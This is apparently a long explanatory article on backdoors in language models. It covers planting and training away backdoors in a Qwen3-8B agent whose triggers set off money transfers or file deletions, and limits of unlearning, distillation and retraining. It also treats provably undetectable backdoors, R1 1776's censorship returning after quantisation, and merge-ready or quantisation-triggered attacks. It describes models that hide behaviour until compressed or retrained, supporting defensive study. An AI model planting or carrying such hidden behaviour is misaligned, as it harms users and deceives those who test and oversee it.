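### Planting a second backdoor and training it away

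The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about eight billion weights. It worked as an agent in a simulated environment, where it called software tools to run errands, manage office files and handle bank accounts.

In the first phase, the researchers acted as the attacker and fine-tuned backdoor A into the model. They chose from nine triggers, including a user in Reykjavik, an internet address in a certain range, a request in French, and a very formal tone. Each could set off any of seven actions, such as changing a password, transferring money, or deleting a file. The triggers worked almost every time, and the actions almost never occurred without them.

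In the second phase, the researchers acted as a defender who knew nothing about A. They installed backdoor B on top of A, with a different trigger and action. In the third phase, they trained B away with examples in which B's trigger was present but the model behaved properly. In one version of this training, the model simply did the user's task. In the other, it said it had noticed the trigger, declined the planted action and then did the task.

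A real defender would give B a harmless action. In the experiments, B's action came from the same list as A's, so the defender's backdoor might also transfer money.

The researchers measured A's attack success rate at each stage. They had trained the model to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before it acted, so they could count separately how often it detected a trigger. They also checked whether A's trigger had begun to set off B's action.

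### What happened when the second backdoor went in

| Outcome for backdoor A | What A's trigger did after B's installation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Almost never set off A's action (under 5%) | 56 |
| Rerouted | Almost never set off A's action, but the model still recognised it at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | Fell between the other categories | 10 |
| Persistent | Still set off A's action at least half the time | 15 |
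| No result | B failed to install | 15 |

These numbers are counts, although they look like percentages because B installed successfully in exactly 100 of the 115 experiments. Huang and colleagues report a 56% erasure rate among those 100, which falls to 49% if the 15 failed installations are included. A failed installation is not a great problem for a defender, who knows B's trigger and can see that B did not install.

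Only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" cases fit the label, in that A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time. In the other 11, the model mostly recognised the trigger without carrying out either action. A few models in the "erased" group no longer announced A's trigger but did respond to it with B's action. Rerouting would be a fairly good result if B's action were harmless, as a real defender would ensure.

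Backdoor A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. This may be an artefact of the experiment, because triggers of the same type shared an announcement phrase, and a real attacker is unlikely to have picked the defender's phrase. The buyer also doesn't know which type of trigger to choose. No other factor the researchers compared clearly predicted which backdoors would survive, including the kind of action and whether they had trained the whole model or only an adapter.

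One hidden detail that did seem to matter was which larger model wrote the examples used to plant A. The researchers usually used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but they rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors with examples from Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Both versions worked every time at first. After they installed B, the Kimi versions still worked 54–77% of the time, but four of the five Qwen versions were gone. Five cases are too few to explain the difference, but they suggest that two backdoors with the same trigger and action can differ greatly in how hard they are to remove.

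### What happened when it came out again

The third phase stopped most of the remaining backdoors. In the table, "cleared" means that an original backdoor's success rate was below 5% afterwards.

| Backdoors the attacker planted | What the defender trained away | Original backdoors cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One | A new backdoor, by having the model just do the task | 21 of 22 |
| One | A new backdoor, by having the model announce the trigger and refuse | 14 of 18 |
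| Two to four | A new backdoor, by having the model just do the task | 19 of 21 |
| Two to four | One of the originals, whose trigger the defender knew | 52 of 60 |

Ignoring the trigger seems to work better than refusing, but a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The 40 runs in those rows also over-represent backdoors that B's installation had already stopped, weakened or diverted, so they are an easier test than 40 fully persistent backdoors would have been.

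An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors together. When there were several, installing B erased only 28 of 78 (36%), though most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partial rather than fully persistent. The last row of the table, 52 of 60, applies only to a defender who has already discovered one of the original triggers. Even then, a single surviving backdoor is enough for the attacker. In one model, the researchers removed a backdoor that responded to an internet address, but another, which transferred money when the user wrote in French, still worked every time.

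The method needs little computing power, since each round of training ran on a single graphics processor. Training the model to ignore the trigger lowered its completion rate on ordinary tasks by about 4 percentage points, and the untouched model completed only 50–69% of them. But planting a backdoor can do more damage than removing one. At the researchers' standard training speed, two of the seven backdoors they examined in detail left the model completing 4% or less of its ordinary tasks. A buyer would notice this in normal testing and could try a different training speed.

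These results come from one fairly small model in one simulated environment, and Huang and colleagues did not design their backdoors to resist removal. Cui and colleagues' P-Trojan, which survived two rounds of fine-tuning almost intact, would be a harder test. The researchers also built A and B to the same pattern, in which the model announces the trigger and then carries out a fixed task. Removing B may therefore have affected A more than it would affect a backdoor planted by someone else.

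### Traces that remained inside the model

The researchers examined one cleaned model with a tool called the J-lens, which lists the words that each layer's activity makes more likely. Before cleaning, when the model was given an address in the trigger range, words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35. After cleaning, words suited to the user's task dominated the final layers and the model behaved normally, but words related to the backdoor were still among the top ten at some intermediate layers.

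These traces don't prove that the backdoor could return. In the uncleaned model, similar words stayed prominent almost to the last layer even when the address was harmless and the model behaved well, so these words can be present without the backdoor action following. The researchers also calibrated the lens on 64–160 of their own backdoor and cleaning examples, whereas its inventors used about 1,000 general texts. This difference may have made backdoor-related words more likely to show up.

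A more direct test would be to train the cleaned model further and check whether the action came back, as the backdoor did in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*. Huang and colleagues do not report such a test.

### How to tell suppression from removal

A behaviour is suppressed if the model no longer shows it but the weights still hold what is needed to produce it. It is removed if the weights no longer hold what is needed. In NIST's terms for erasing storage drives, suppression is closer to clearing and removal is closer to purging.

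Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition for facts. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that learned this would have ended up with slightly different weights. A removal method has fully worked if the weights it leaves behind would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. In symbols:

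I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after the removal method is applied, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They applied a removal method to a set of unrelated facts that a model knew, then retrained the model on four-fifths of those facts and asked it about the rest. Learning the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so if the model could answer the held-back questions again, the removal method must have left the information in its weights.

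They compared the treated model's score with the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original scored 80% on the held-back facts and the treated model scored 72%, the recovery rate would be 72 ÷ 80 = 90%.

The researchers tried three removal methods on Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 facts and held back 157 for testing. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, so the methods had hidden most of the information rather than removed it. For invented birthdays, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the rate was below 35% with two of the three methods. The questions were multiple choice, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31%, so those two methods probably left little to recover.

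Backdoors usually enter a model through fine-tuning, so the birthday result is more relevant to a buyer, and it is fairly encouraging. But it comes from a single dataset, the third method left most of the birthdays recoverable, and the researchers knew exactly what they wanted to remove.

Recovering information with this test proves that it was hidden, but failing to recover it does not prove that it is gone. If a model hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger checked a difficult case by building a model that hid certain birthdays while still giving similar ones. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. To run such a test on a backdoor, a buyer would need to know several of its triggers, to restore the behaviour for some and check the others.

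### Pruning and targeted unlearning

Pruning deletes weights or whole units from a network. The units a backdoor uses may stay mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, so an owner can run clean data through the model and delete the units that hardly respond. This takes little computing power and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

Huang and colleagues cite *Fine-Pruning*, a 2018 paper by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg that predates today's large language models. *Fine-Pruning* found that neither pruning nor fine-tuning alone may be enough against sophisticated backdoors, but that the two together could weaken or remove some. Pruning can also delete useful abilities, because the model may need a unit that barely activates on the buyer's data for a skill the data did not cover. Shang and colleagues damaged a language model when they removed a large share of its weights.

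Targeted unlearning trains a model to lose something specific, usually in a short round of fine-tuning. One common method minimises this quantity:

loss = −(error on material to forget) + (error on material to keep)

The minus sign makes the training increase the model's errors on the first kind of material. Increasing them too much can ruin the model, and *K-Bench* (2026) warns that methods that change the weights can catastrophically damage general ability. Other methods intervene while the model is running, without changing the weights. This preserves the model's abilities but may only suppress the output.

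Applying a removal method more strongly does not necessarily work either. Deeb and Roger applied one so strongly that accuracy on the material they wanted to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back the facts they had tried to remove.

The greater difficulty with an unknown backdoor is that unlearning needs examples of what to forget. A buyer who had such examples would know the trigger and could probably correct the behaviour with ordinary training.

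### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation avoids the old weights altogether if the student starts from random ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed why this can matter in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly, even on Korean text, so it appeared to have lost its Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

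A network with random starting weights, trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Both students copied the same teacher, so the difference came from their starting weights.

A real owner has no English-only model to copy, so the researchers applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and used the result as the teacher. Its students still relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did.

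Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried scrambling the old ones only partly:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6, β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a random number of 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. The unscrambled model then teaches the scrambled copy until the copy reaches 95% of the unscrambled model's performance on the material to keep, or until the training data runs out. A higher α removes more, and the copy then takes longer to repair.

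At its strongest setting, this matched the results of retraining from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. However, the researchers counted compute in training steps, and each step also runs the teacher. That adds roughly a third to the arithmetic when both models are the same size, so the real saving could be small or nil. The saving in labour is clearer, because people had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

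Lee and colleagues also tried to remove hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between removing the hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability. They blame too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google used to train the model.

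In principle, distillation is well suited to removing an unknown backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the prompts, the teacher never produces the planted behaviour for the student to learn, and a newly initialised student has no old weights that could retain it. But Lee and colleagues tested known abilities that they had already suppressed, not hidden backdoors. Partial scrambling is riskier still, because a buyer who cannot test for the backdoor cannot tell how much scrambling is enough. A teacher can also pass some traits to a student through outputs that seem unrelated to those traits.

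### Retraining from scratch

Retraining on checked data comes closest to certain removal, because the new model is never trained on the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues treated it as the gold standard for judging other methods. Their model trained only on English could still learn Korean, but only at the pace of a model new to the language.

This option costs as much as the original training, and someone must also check the data. A person reading a thousand tokens per second would need about 475 years to read 15 trillion. Automatic filters are faster, but they could misclassify doctored examples like Khilar's as ordinary errors.

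A buyer with a reliable lineage record may be able to avoid most of this by going back to a trustworthy public base model and repeating only the later fine-tuning, if they can get and check the data for those stages.

### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can hide some backdoors from any efficient search. The proofs apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and rest on cryptographic assumptions.

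One construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, like those that developers attach to model files. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and checks whether the rest is a valid signature for it. If it is, the component overrides the classifier's output. Without the attacker's private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, exist. A buyer who has the weights might still notice the added component, which the researchers did not try to disguise.

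Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has every weight and all the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers it starts from with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. These proofs cover only networks with a single hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. Large language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them.

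The paper also shows that further training can fail completely. An attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a proportionate increase in size, so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent cannot change it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the error. Suppose a network stores a weight of 0.50 three times and uses the middle value. Changing one copy to 0.51 leaves the middle value at 0.50 and the error unchanged, so the calculated adjustment for every copy is zero.

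A buyer would soon notice a model that could not learn anything. But Goldwasser and colleagues add that most natural versions of their signature backdoor resist gradient descent too, so an attacker may not need to freeze the rest of the model.

These attackers control more than the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor planted only through the labels on training examples cannot have the same protection. Such a backdoor works only if the model learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails.

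Kaneko tested this on four models with 7–9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the backdoor was supposed to respond when the number in one secret position was at least 512. The models learned to follow this rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When Kaneko used a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

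The theorem concerns working out the trigger, not removing the backdoor, and it assumes that the defender already has typical examples of the trigger, which a buyer usually lacks. Kaneko found that an existing search tool could supply good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but most runs failed at ten. Kaneko also told the tool what the planted response was, which a buyer would not know.

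### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. It compares these methods to handwashing, which removes germs you cannot see.

Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1. A suspect model answers correctly for almost every x, but an attacker has made it answer 100 when x = 5. A user who wants the answer for 5 can ask about two random points instead, such as 2 and 4. The model answers 5 and 9, and extending the line through those points gives 11, the correct answer. The user repeats this with other pairs and takes the median, in case some of those points are also corrupted. The points need to come from the whole range, because an attacker could easily corrupt 4.9 and 5.1 as well.

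The researchers proved that similar methods work for linear functions with many inputs, for polynomials and for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. The user does not need the model's weights, but the model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with random samples. The user must also assume that the correct answers lie close to a function of one of these kinds, and the proofs require the inputs to be spread evenly over their range.

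The basic method can make small errors much larger. For a linear function with 1,000 inputs, it guarantees a final error of at most 1 only if the model's usual errors are below 0.00005.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some problems, any method of this kind needs about as many examples to clean a model as it would take to train a new one. This happens when the correct answers follow no pattern, because the model's answers to other questions then give no information about the one the user cares about. Chatbots are not among the favourable cases, because prompts are not spread evenly over all possible text and good answers follow no known formula this simple.

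## R1 1776: censorship that returned when a model was compressed

DeepSeek's R1 model would not discuss many subjects that are politically sensitive in China. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it to do so and named its version R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity's task was easier than that of someone who buys a backdoored model, because Perplexity knew what to remove. Its tests found almost no remaining censorship, but a compressed copy of one of its models still refused to discuss many of the same subjects, and Perplexity was running a compressed model for its own customers.

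### What R1 would not discuss

R1's censorship is in its weights, so it remains when someone runs the model on their own computer, unlike the separate filters that some chatbot websites use. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,030 English prompts that trigger it. They first discarded any prompt that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, to separate R1's political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An earlier collection of prompts on Chinese politics had mixed the two, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of those prompts.

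R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on the censored prompts it skipped the reasoning. In 97.3% of these cases it gave a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, for example that Taiwan has always been part of China. In the other 2.7% it refused. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) describes another form of censorship, in which sensitive material appears in R1's reasoning but not in its final answer. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss most of the censorship.

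### How Perplexity retrained and tested the model

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity trained R1 1776. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages, used it to select 40,000 prompts, and discarded those containing personal information. It then wrote or obtained a factual answer to each prompt, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. Perplexity did not disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

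*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that fine-tuning writes avoidance patterns into the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Perplexity therefore had to train new behaviours over the old ones.

Perplexity's page for the full-size model, *R1 1776*, describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how likely the model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer, so the test covered stock answers as well as refusals. The judges rated all of R1 1776's answers as uncensored, whereas the original R1 had censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive prompts. The original's result shows that the prompts could provoke the behaviour. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The largest published drop was from 80.96% to 79.8%, on competition mathematics.

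### The smaller model and its ancestors

Perplexity released two models that are easy to confuse. The full-size R1 1776 has 671 billion weights and derives directly from R1. The smaller one has about 70 billion and derives from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama on R1's outputs, which produced a model that refused many of the same topics as R1. Perplexity then made its own version of that model.

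Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* is ambiguous about that last step. Perplexity lists DeepSeek's distilled Llama as the parent in the card's structured field, but describes the model in the text below as a distilled version of R1 1776. Both statements would be true if Perplexity started from DeepSeek's weights and trained them on R1 1776's answers, but Perplexity does not confirm this in the card.

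The card lists a "China Censorship" score of 80.53 for DeepSeek's distilled Llama and 0.2 for Perplexity's version. If these are percentages, Perplexity's 70-billion-weight model failed on about two prompts in 1,000. That is excellent, but not quite the perfect result reported for the full-size model.

### Finding refused topics without a list

Perplexity tested the model on topics already known to be censored in China. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) built a crawler that looks for topics a model refuses to discuss, without being given a list of them.

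The crawler starts by asking the model about "a sensitive topic". It also supplies the first words of the model's reasoning, phrased as if the model were recalling the subjects it must avoid. Language models tend to continue text they appear to have begun, so the model lists those subjects. The crawler keeps the first ten entries, translates any Chinese ones into English and drops near-duplicates.

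Next, the crawler checks whether the model refuses each topic, since the suggestive opening could have led the model to invent some. The model writes six ordinary requests about the topic and then tries to answer them without the opening words. If it refuses at least half, the crawler counts the topic as refused and can use it to start another round. At the end, a language model groups the refused topics.

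Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public. It found 30 of the 36 kinds of request that the model had learned to refuse, compared with 28 when the researchers simply asked the model what it would not discuss. The advantage was much clearer with DeepSeek's distilled Llama, where the crawler found many refusals about Chinese politics and asking directly revealed none. However, because the crawler missed 6 of Tulu's 36 known topics, it cannot be used to certify that a model has no refusals left.

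### What the compressed copy refused

The researchers ran the crawler on an 8-bit copy of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model and found that it refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including Taiwan and Xinjiang, human rights, the Chinese political system and the COVID-19 pandemic. The original 16-bit version refused none of them.

When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit version reasoned about the question and described the protests. The 8-bit copy skipped the reasoning and replied, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." Naseh and colleagues had recorded the same sentence from the original R1. An 8-bit copy of Meta's Llama did not refuse questions on these political topics, so compression does not create such refusals in every model. Compression most likely brought back behaviour inherited from DeepSeek.

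The missing reasoning is a useful warning sign, but probably not the main cause of the refusals. DeepSeek's distilled Llama skipped its reasoning in 96% of its refusals. But when the researchers forced it to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three.

Perplexity's online service behaved similarly. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the service was running a quantised model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The researchers do not say how, or which size of model the service was running, so their crawl of the smaller model does not test the full-size release.

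An earlier test may have found the same fault. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (4 March 2025) reported that Perplexity's free version of R1 1776 handled most contentious topics with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers were largely unchanged. It still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times". Compression could explain this, but Rager and colleagues found that the 8-bit copy was censored in both languages. Alternatively, Perplexity's retraining may have worked less well in Chinese. An outsider with access only to the online service could not separate the two causes.

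### How rounding can undo retraining

Fine-tuning often changes weights so little that rounding can erase the change. Suppose retraining moves one weight from 0.232 to 0.236:

| Stored form | Gap between values | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Very small | 0.232 | 0.236 |
| 8-bit | 0.00625 | 0.23125 | 0.2375 |
| 4-bit | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 8-bit copy keeps the change and slightly enlarges it, while the 4-bit copy loses it. If 4-bit compression removes the change to nearly every weight, compressing the retrained model gives almost the same file as compressing the original. A small change can still remain if it crosses a rounding boundary. For example, when a weight moves from 0.249 to 0.251, its 4-bit value jumps from 0.2 to 0.3.

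*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of reversal in models trained to forget specific texts. In one experiment, a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels scored 99.8 on how closely it could continue passages from them. The forgetting procedure reduced the score to 0.4, and 4-bit compression then raised it to 66.0. A comparison model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3 before compression and 13.6 afterwards, so compression did not itself add knowledge of the novels. Across the forgetting methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, compression raised the average share of targeted knowledge retained from 21% to 83%.

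Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured the effect of rounding in a Llama model with seven billion weights. A forgetting procedure had changed the weights by an average of 0.00003. When they rounded both versions of the weights, 99% matched at 8 bits and more than 99.9% matched at 4 bits.

This explanation is plausible for R1 1776, but nobody in these studies tested it on that model, and there is some evidence against it. Perplexity's problem appeared at 8 bits, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiments 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. The Harry Potter score, for instance, rose only from 0.4 to 0.9. Perplexity may have changed its model's weights less than Zhang and colleagues did, or small changes to the weights may affect refusals more than the ability to recite a novel.

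*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, on a set of news articles, 4-bit compression raised retained knowledge from about 13% to 54%. The paper offers another explanation, arguing that forgetting often holds only within a narrow range of weight values, so even a small shift can bring the old behaviour back. On this account, rounding can revive the behaviour by pushing the model out of that range, without restoring the original weights.

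Researchers could test both ideas on R1 1776, because the weights of Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model and its DeepSeek parent are public. They could round both models in the same way and count how many values match. They could also add random noise, about as large as the rounding errors, to Perplexity's weights. If the noise also brought back the refusals, the narrow-range explanation would look stronger.

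A developer can make retraining more likely to survive compression by changing the weights more, but this can damage the model. Zhang and colleagues used larger training steps on the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. In the Harry Potter experiment, this cut the score after 4-bit compression from 66.0 to zero. The score for related material the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. Mishra and Mehreen instead trained the model's outputs to differ from the original's by a minimum margin. In their news experiment, the best comparable score after 4-bit compression was 24.2, against 24.4 without the margin, although they present the method as a solution.

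### Models built to change after the test

An attacker could produce a similar effect on purpose, though nothing suggests that DeepSeek or Perplexity intended the censorship to return. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) built a model that wrote secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after 8-bit compression. A buyer who tested the published file and then compressed it would have triggered the bad behaviour themselves. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops this kind of attack further. These experiments show that 8-bit rounding can be enough to reverse a behaviour, at least when someone has prepared the model for it.

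The buyer's own fine-tuning can also trigger hidden behaviour. In *Watch your steps* (2025), researchers prepared two small language models to behave normally until a user trained them further. After that training, the models inserted the word "McDonald" in up to about half of their answers. This happened with three of the four training datasets, while the fourth worked against the behaviour. The behaviour could persist through 10,000 training steps, so further training did not reliably remove it. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) extends the idea to image models whose new owner retrains every weight, whereas some earlier attacks relied on part of the model staying fixed.

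A buyer who tests only the downloaded file cannot rule out either attack. They need to test the model again after compression or fine-tuning, and on more than the task they trained it for. Even then, they could miss a behaviour that also needs a secret trigger.

### What 1,000 clean answers can establish

Suppose a model censors a fraction p of its answers to a certain kind of prompt. If the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no censorship in 1,000 answers is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. A tester who sees no censored answers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the censorship rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 censored answers in a million. For the smaller model, two censored answers in 1,000 would give an upper limit of about 0.6%.

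These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test. If Perplexity spread 1,000 prompts evenly over its 300 topics, each topic had about three. Three clean answers are weak evidence about any one topic, because a model that censored it 63% of the time would still answer all three cleanly about one time in twenty. Several versions of the same question also provide less evidence than separate questions would, and the judges may miss some slanted answers.

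Test results give no upper limit on how often a model censors topics the test didn't cover. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) reports that the Indian technology company Ola appeared to adapt R1 for India soon after R1's release. Ola's version answered questions about China that the original refused, but it would not answer questions critical of Narendra Modi's government. It could therefore have passed a test that covered only Chinese censorship.

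The result also applies only to the exact version tested. Hugging Face lists 18 quantised versions of Perplexity's 70-billion-weight model and 12 of the full-size one, and a score from the 16-bit original does not show how any of them behaves. A test much smaller than the full 1,000 prompts could have caught this fault. The crawler counted a topic as refused only if the model refused at least half the requests about it. At a 50% refusal rate, Perplexity would have had a 97% chance of seeing at least one refusal if it had asked the compressed model five independent questions on one such topic.

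## Merging and distillation: how behaviour passes to a new model

DeepSeek's censorship reached Perplexity's smaller model through R1's answers rather than R1's weights. Merging is more direct because the new model's weights come partly from the old ones. Either method can pass on a behaviour the new model's maker doesn't know about.

### The arithmetic of a merge

Researchers first averaged snapshots from a single training run, and later began to combine separately fine-tuned models, as *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) recounts. Many merging methods start from each model's correction to the shared base model:

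merged weights = base weights + λ × (sum of the corrections)

Plain averaging of N models sets λ to 1/N. Task arithmetic uses a fixed value, often 0.3, however many models go in.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (0.20, 0.20). The first controls a backdoor and the second an ordinary skill. An attacker's model adds (0.80, 0.10) to these weights, and a clean model adds (0, 0.60). Averaging the two models gives (0.20 + 0.40, 0.20 + 0.35) = (0.60, 0.55). If the backdoor works whenever the first weight is above 0.50, it survives this merge.

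Adding more clean models dilutes it. But an attacker who expects a merge can choose a trigger that works with a lower first weight, say anything above 0.35:

| Merge | First weight | Ordinary backdoor (needs 0.50) | Merge-ready backdoor (needs 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with one clean model | 0.60 | Works | Works |
| Average with three clean models | 0.40 | Fails | Works |
| Average with seven clean models | 0.30 | Fails | Fails |
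| Task arithmetic, any number of clean models | 0.44 | Fails | Works |

The example assumes that the clean models do not change the first weight, which is roughly realistic for models trained on different tasks. In *BadMerging*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.042 between the corrections of such models, so training changed their weights in mostly unrelated directions.

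### When a merge weakens a backdoor

Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, proposed merging as a way to clean a suspect model with few resources. They fine-tuned a small language model, BERT, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and planted five kinds of backdoor in separate copies. They then averaged the copies with other models. The table shows the attack success rates for two of the backdoors, one triggered by rare words and the other by an inserted sentence.

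| What the researchers averaged with the backdoored model | Rare words | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A clean model trained on the same reviews | 59% | 35% |
| A clean model trained on IMDB reviews | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Clean models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews | 13% | 5% |
| Four models with other backdoors | 17% | 4% |

An untampered model also gave the attacker's answer to 9% and 4% of these inputs, through ordinary mistakes, so the last two rows are close to the best possible result. The last row is the most surprising because it involves no clean model. Each backdoor was in only one of the five models, and the other four outweighed it.

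The method lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by less than two percentage points. It also worked on Llama 2 and Mistral models with seven billion weights. However, every model in the merge must do the same kind of task.

The IMDB row shows that merging with one clean model may barely weaken a backdoor. Training time also mattered. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes over its data and the clean model for three, the attack still worked 67.3% of the time after merging. A buyer usually doesn't know how long either model trained.

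### When a backdoor survives a merge

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year, using image classifiers. They merged six models, each trained on a different task, and one came from the attacker. Four existing backdoors worked on 89–100% of triggering images before the merge and on less than 30% afterwards. The researchers' own backdoor still worked on 97–100% with each of five merging methods.

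The attack was designed to work however much of the attacker's weight changes the merge kept. Its trigger already pushed the unaltered base model towards the wrong answer, so the attack relied less on the altered weights. The merged model's average accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. A variant could also cause errors in tasks that other contributors had supplied.

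The two studies agree that merging greatly weakens ordinary backdoors. They differ because Arora and colleagues did not test an attacker who had prepared for a merge.

A backdoor's survival also depends on the merging method. Zhang and colleagues merged eight models using task arithmetic, which kept the attacker's share at 0.3, and their backdoor still worked 92.5% of the time. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of plain averaging on language models. A merge-ready backdoor's success fell from 92% with two models to 88% with three, 17% with four and zero with six or seven. These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably used only 24 prompts. Still, the steep drop came as the attacker's share fell from 0.33 to 0.25, a range that includes the 0.3 share in Zhang and colleagues' merge.

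Someone who wants to dilute an unknown backdoor should therefore average many well-trained models. But if the models were trained for different tasks, averaging weakens each one's useful skills, which is why people use task arithmetic. Each extra model could also bring in a backdoor. If one public model in 100 had a merge-ready backdoor, a merge of five would include at least one about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵).

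### A preference passed on through numbers

In distillation, a student model learns from its teacher only through the teacher's outputs, because no weights are copied. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the student can still pick up traits with no visible connection to the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that has the wrong format or contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

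One experiment trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Although the training data never mentioned wolves, the share of the Qwen model's answers that did rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after it.

When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order, much less of the preference passed to GPT-4.1 nano. The preference also did not pass from a GPT-4.1 teacher to a Qwen student.

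### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues' explanation for that failure is mathematical. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change:

(student's change) · (teacher's change) ≥ 0

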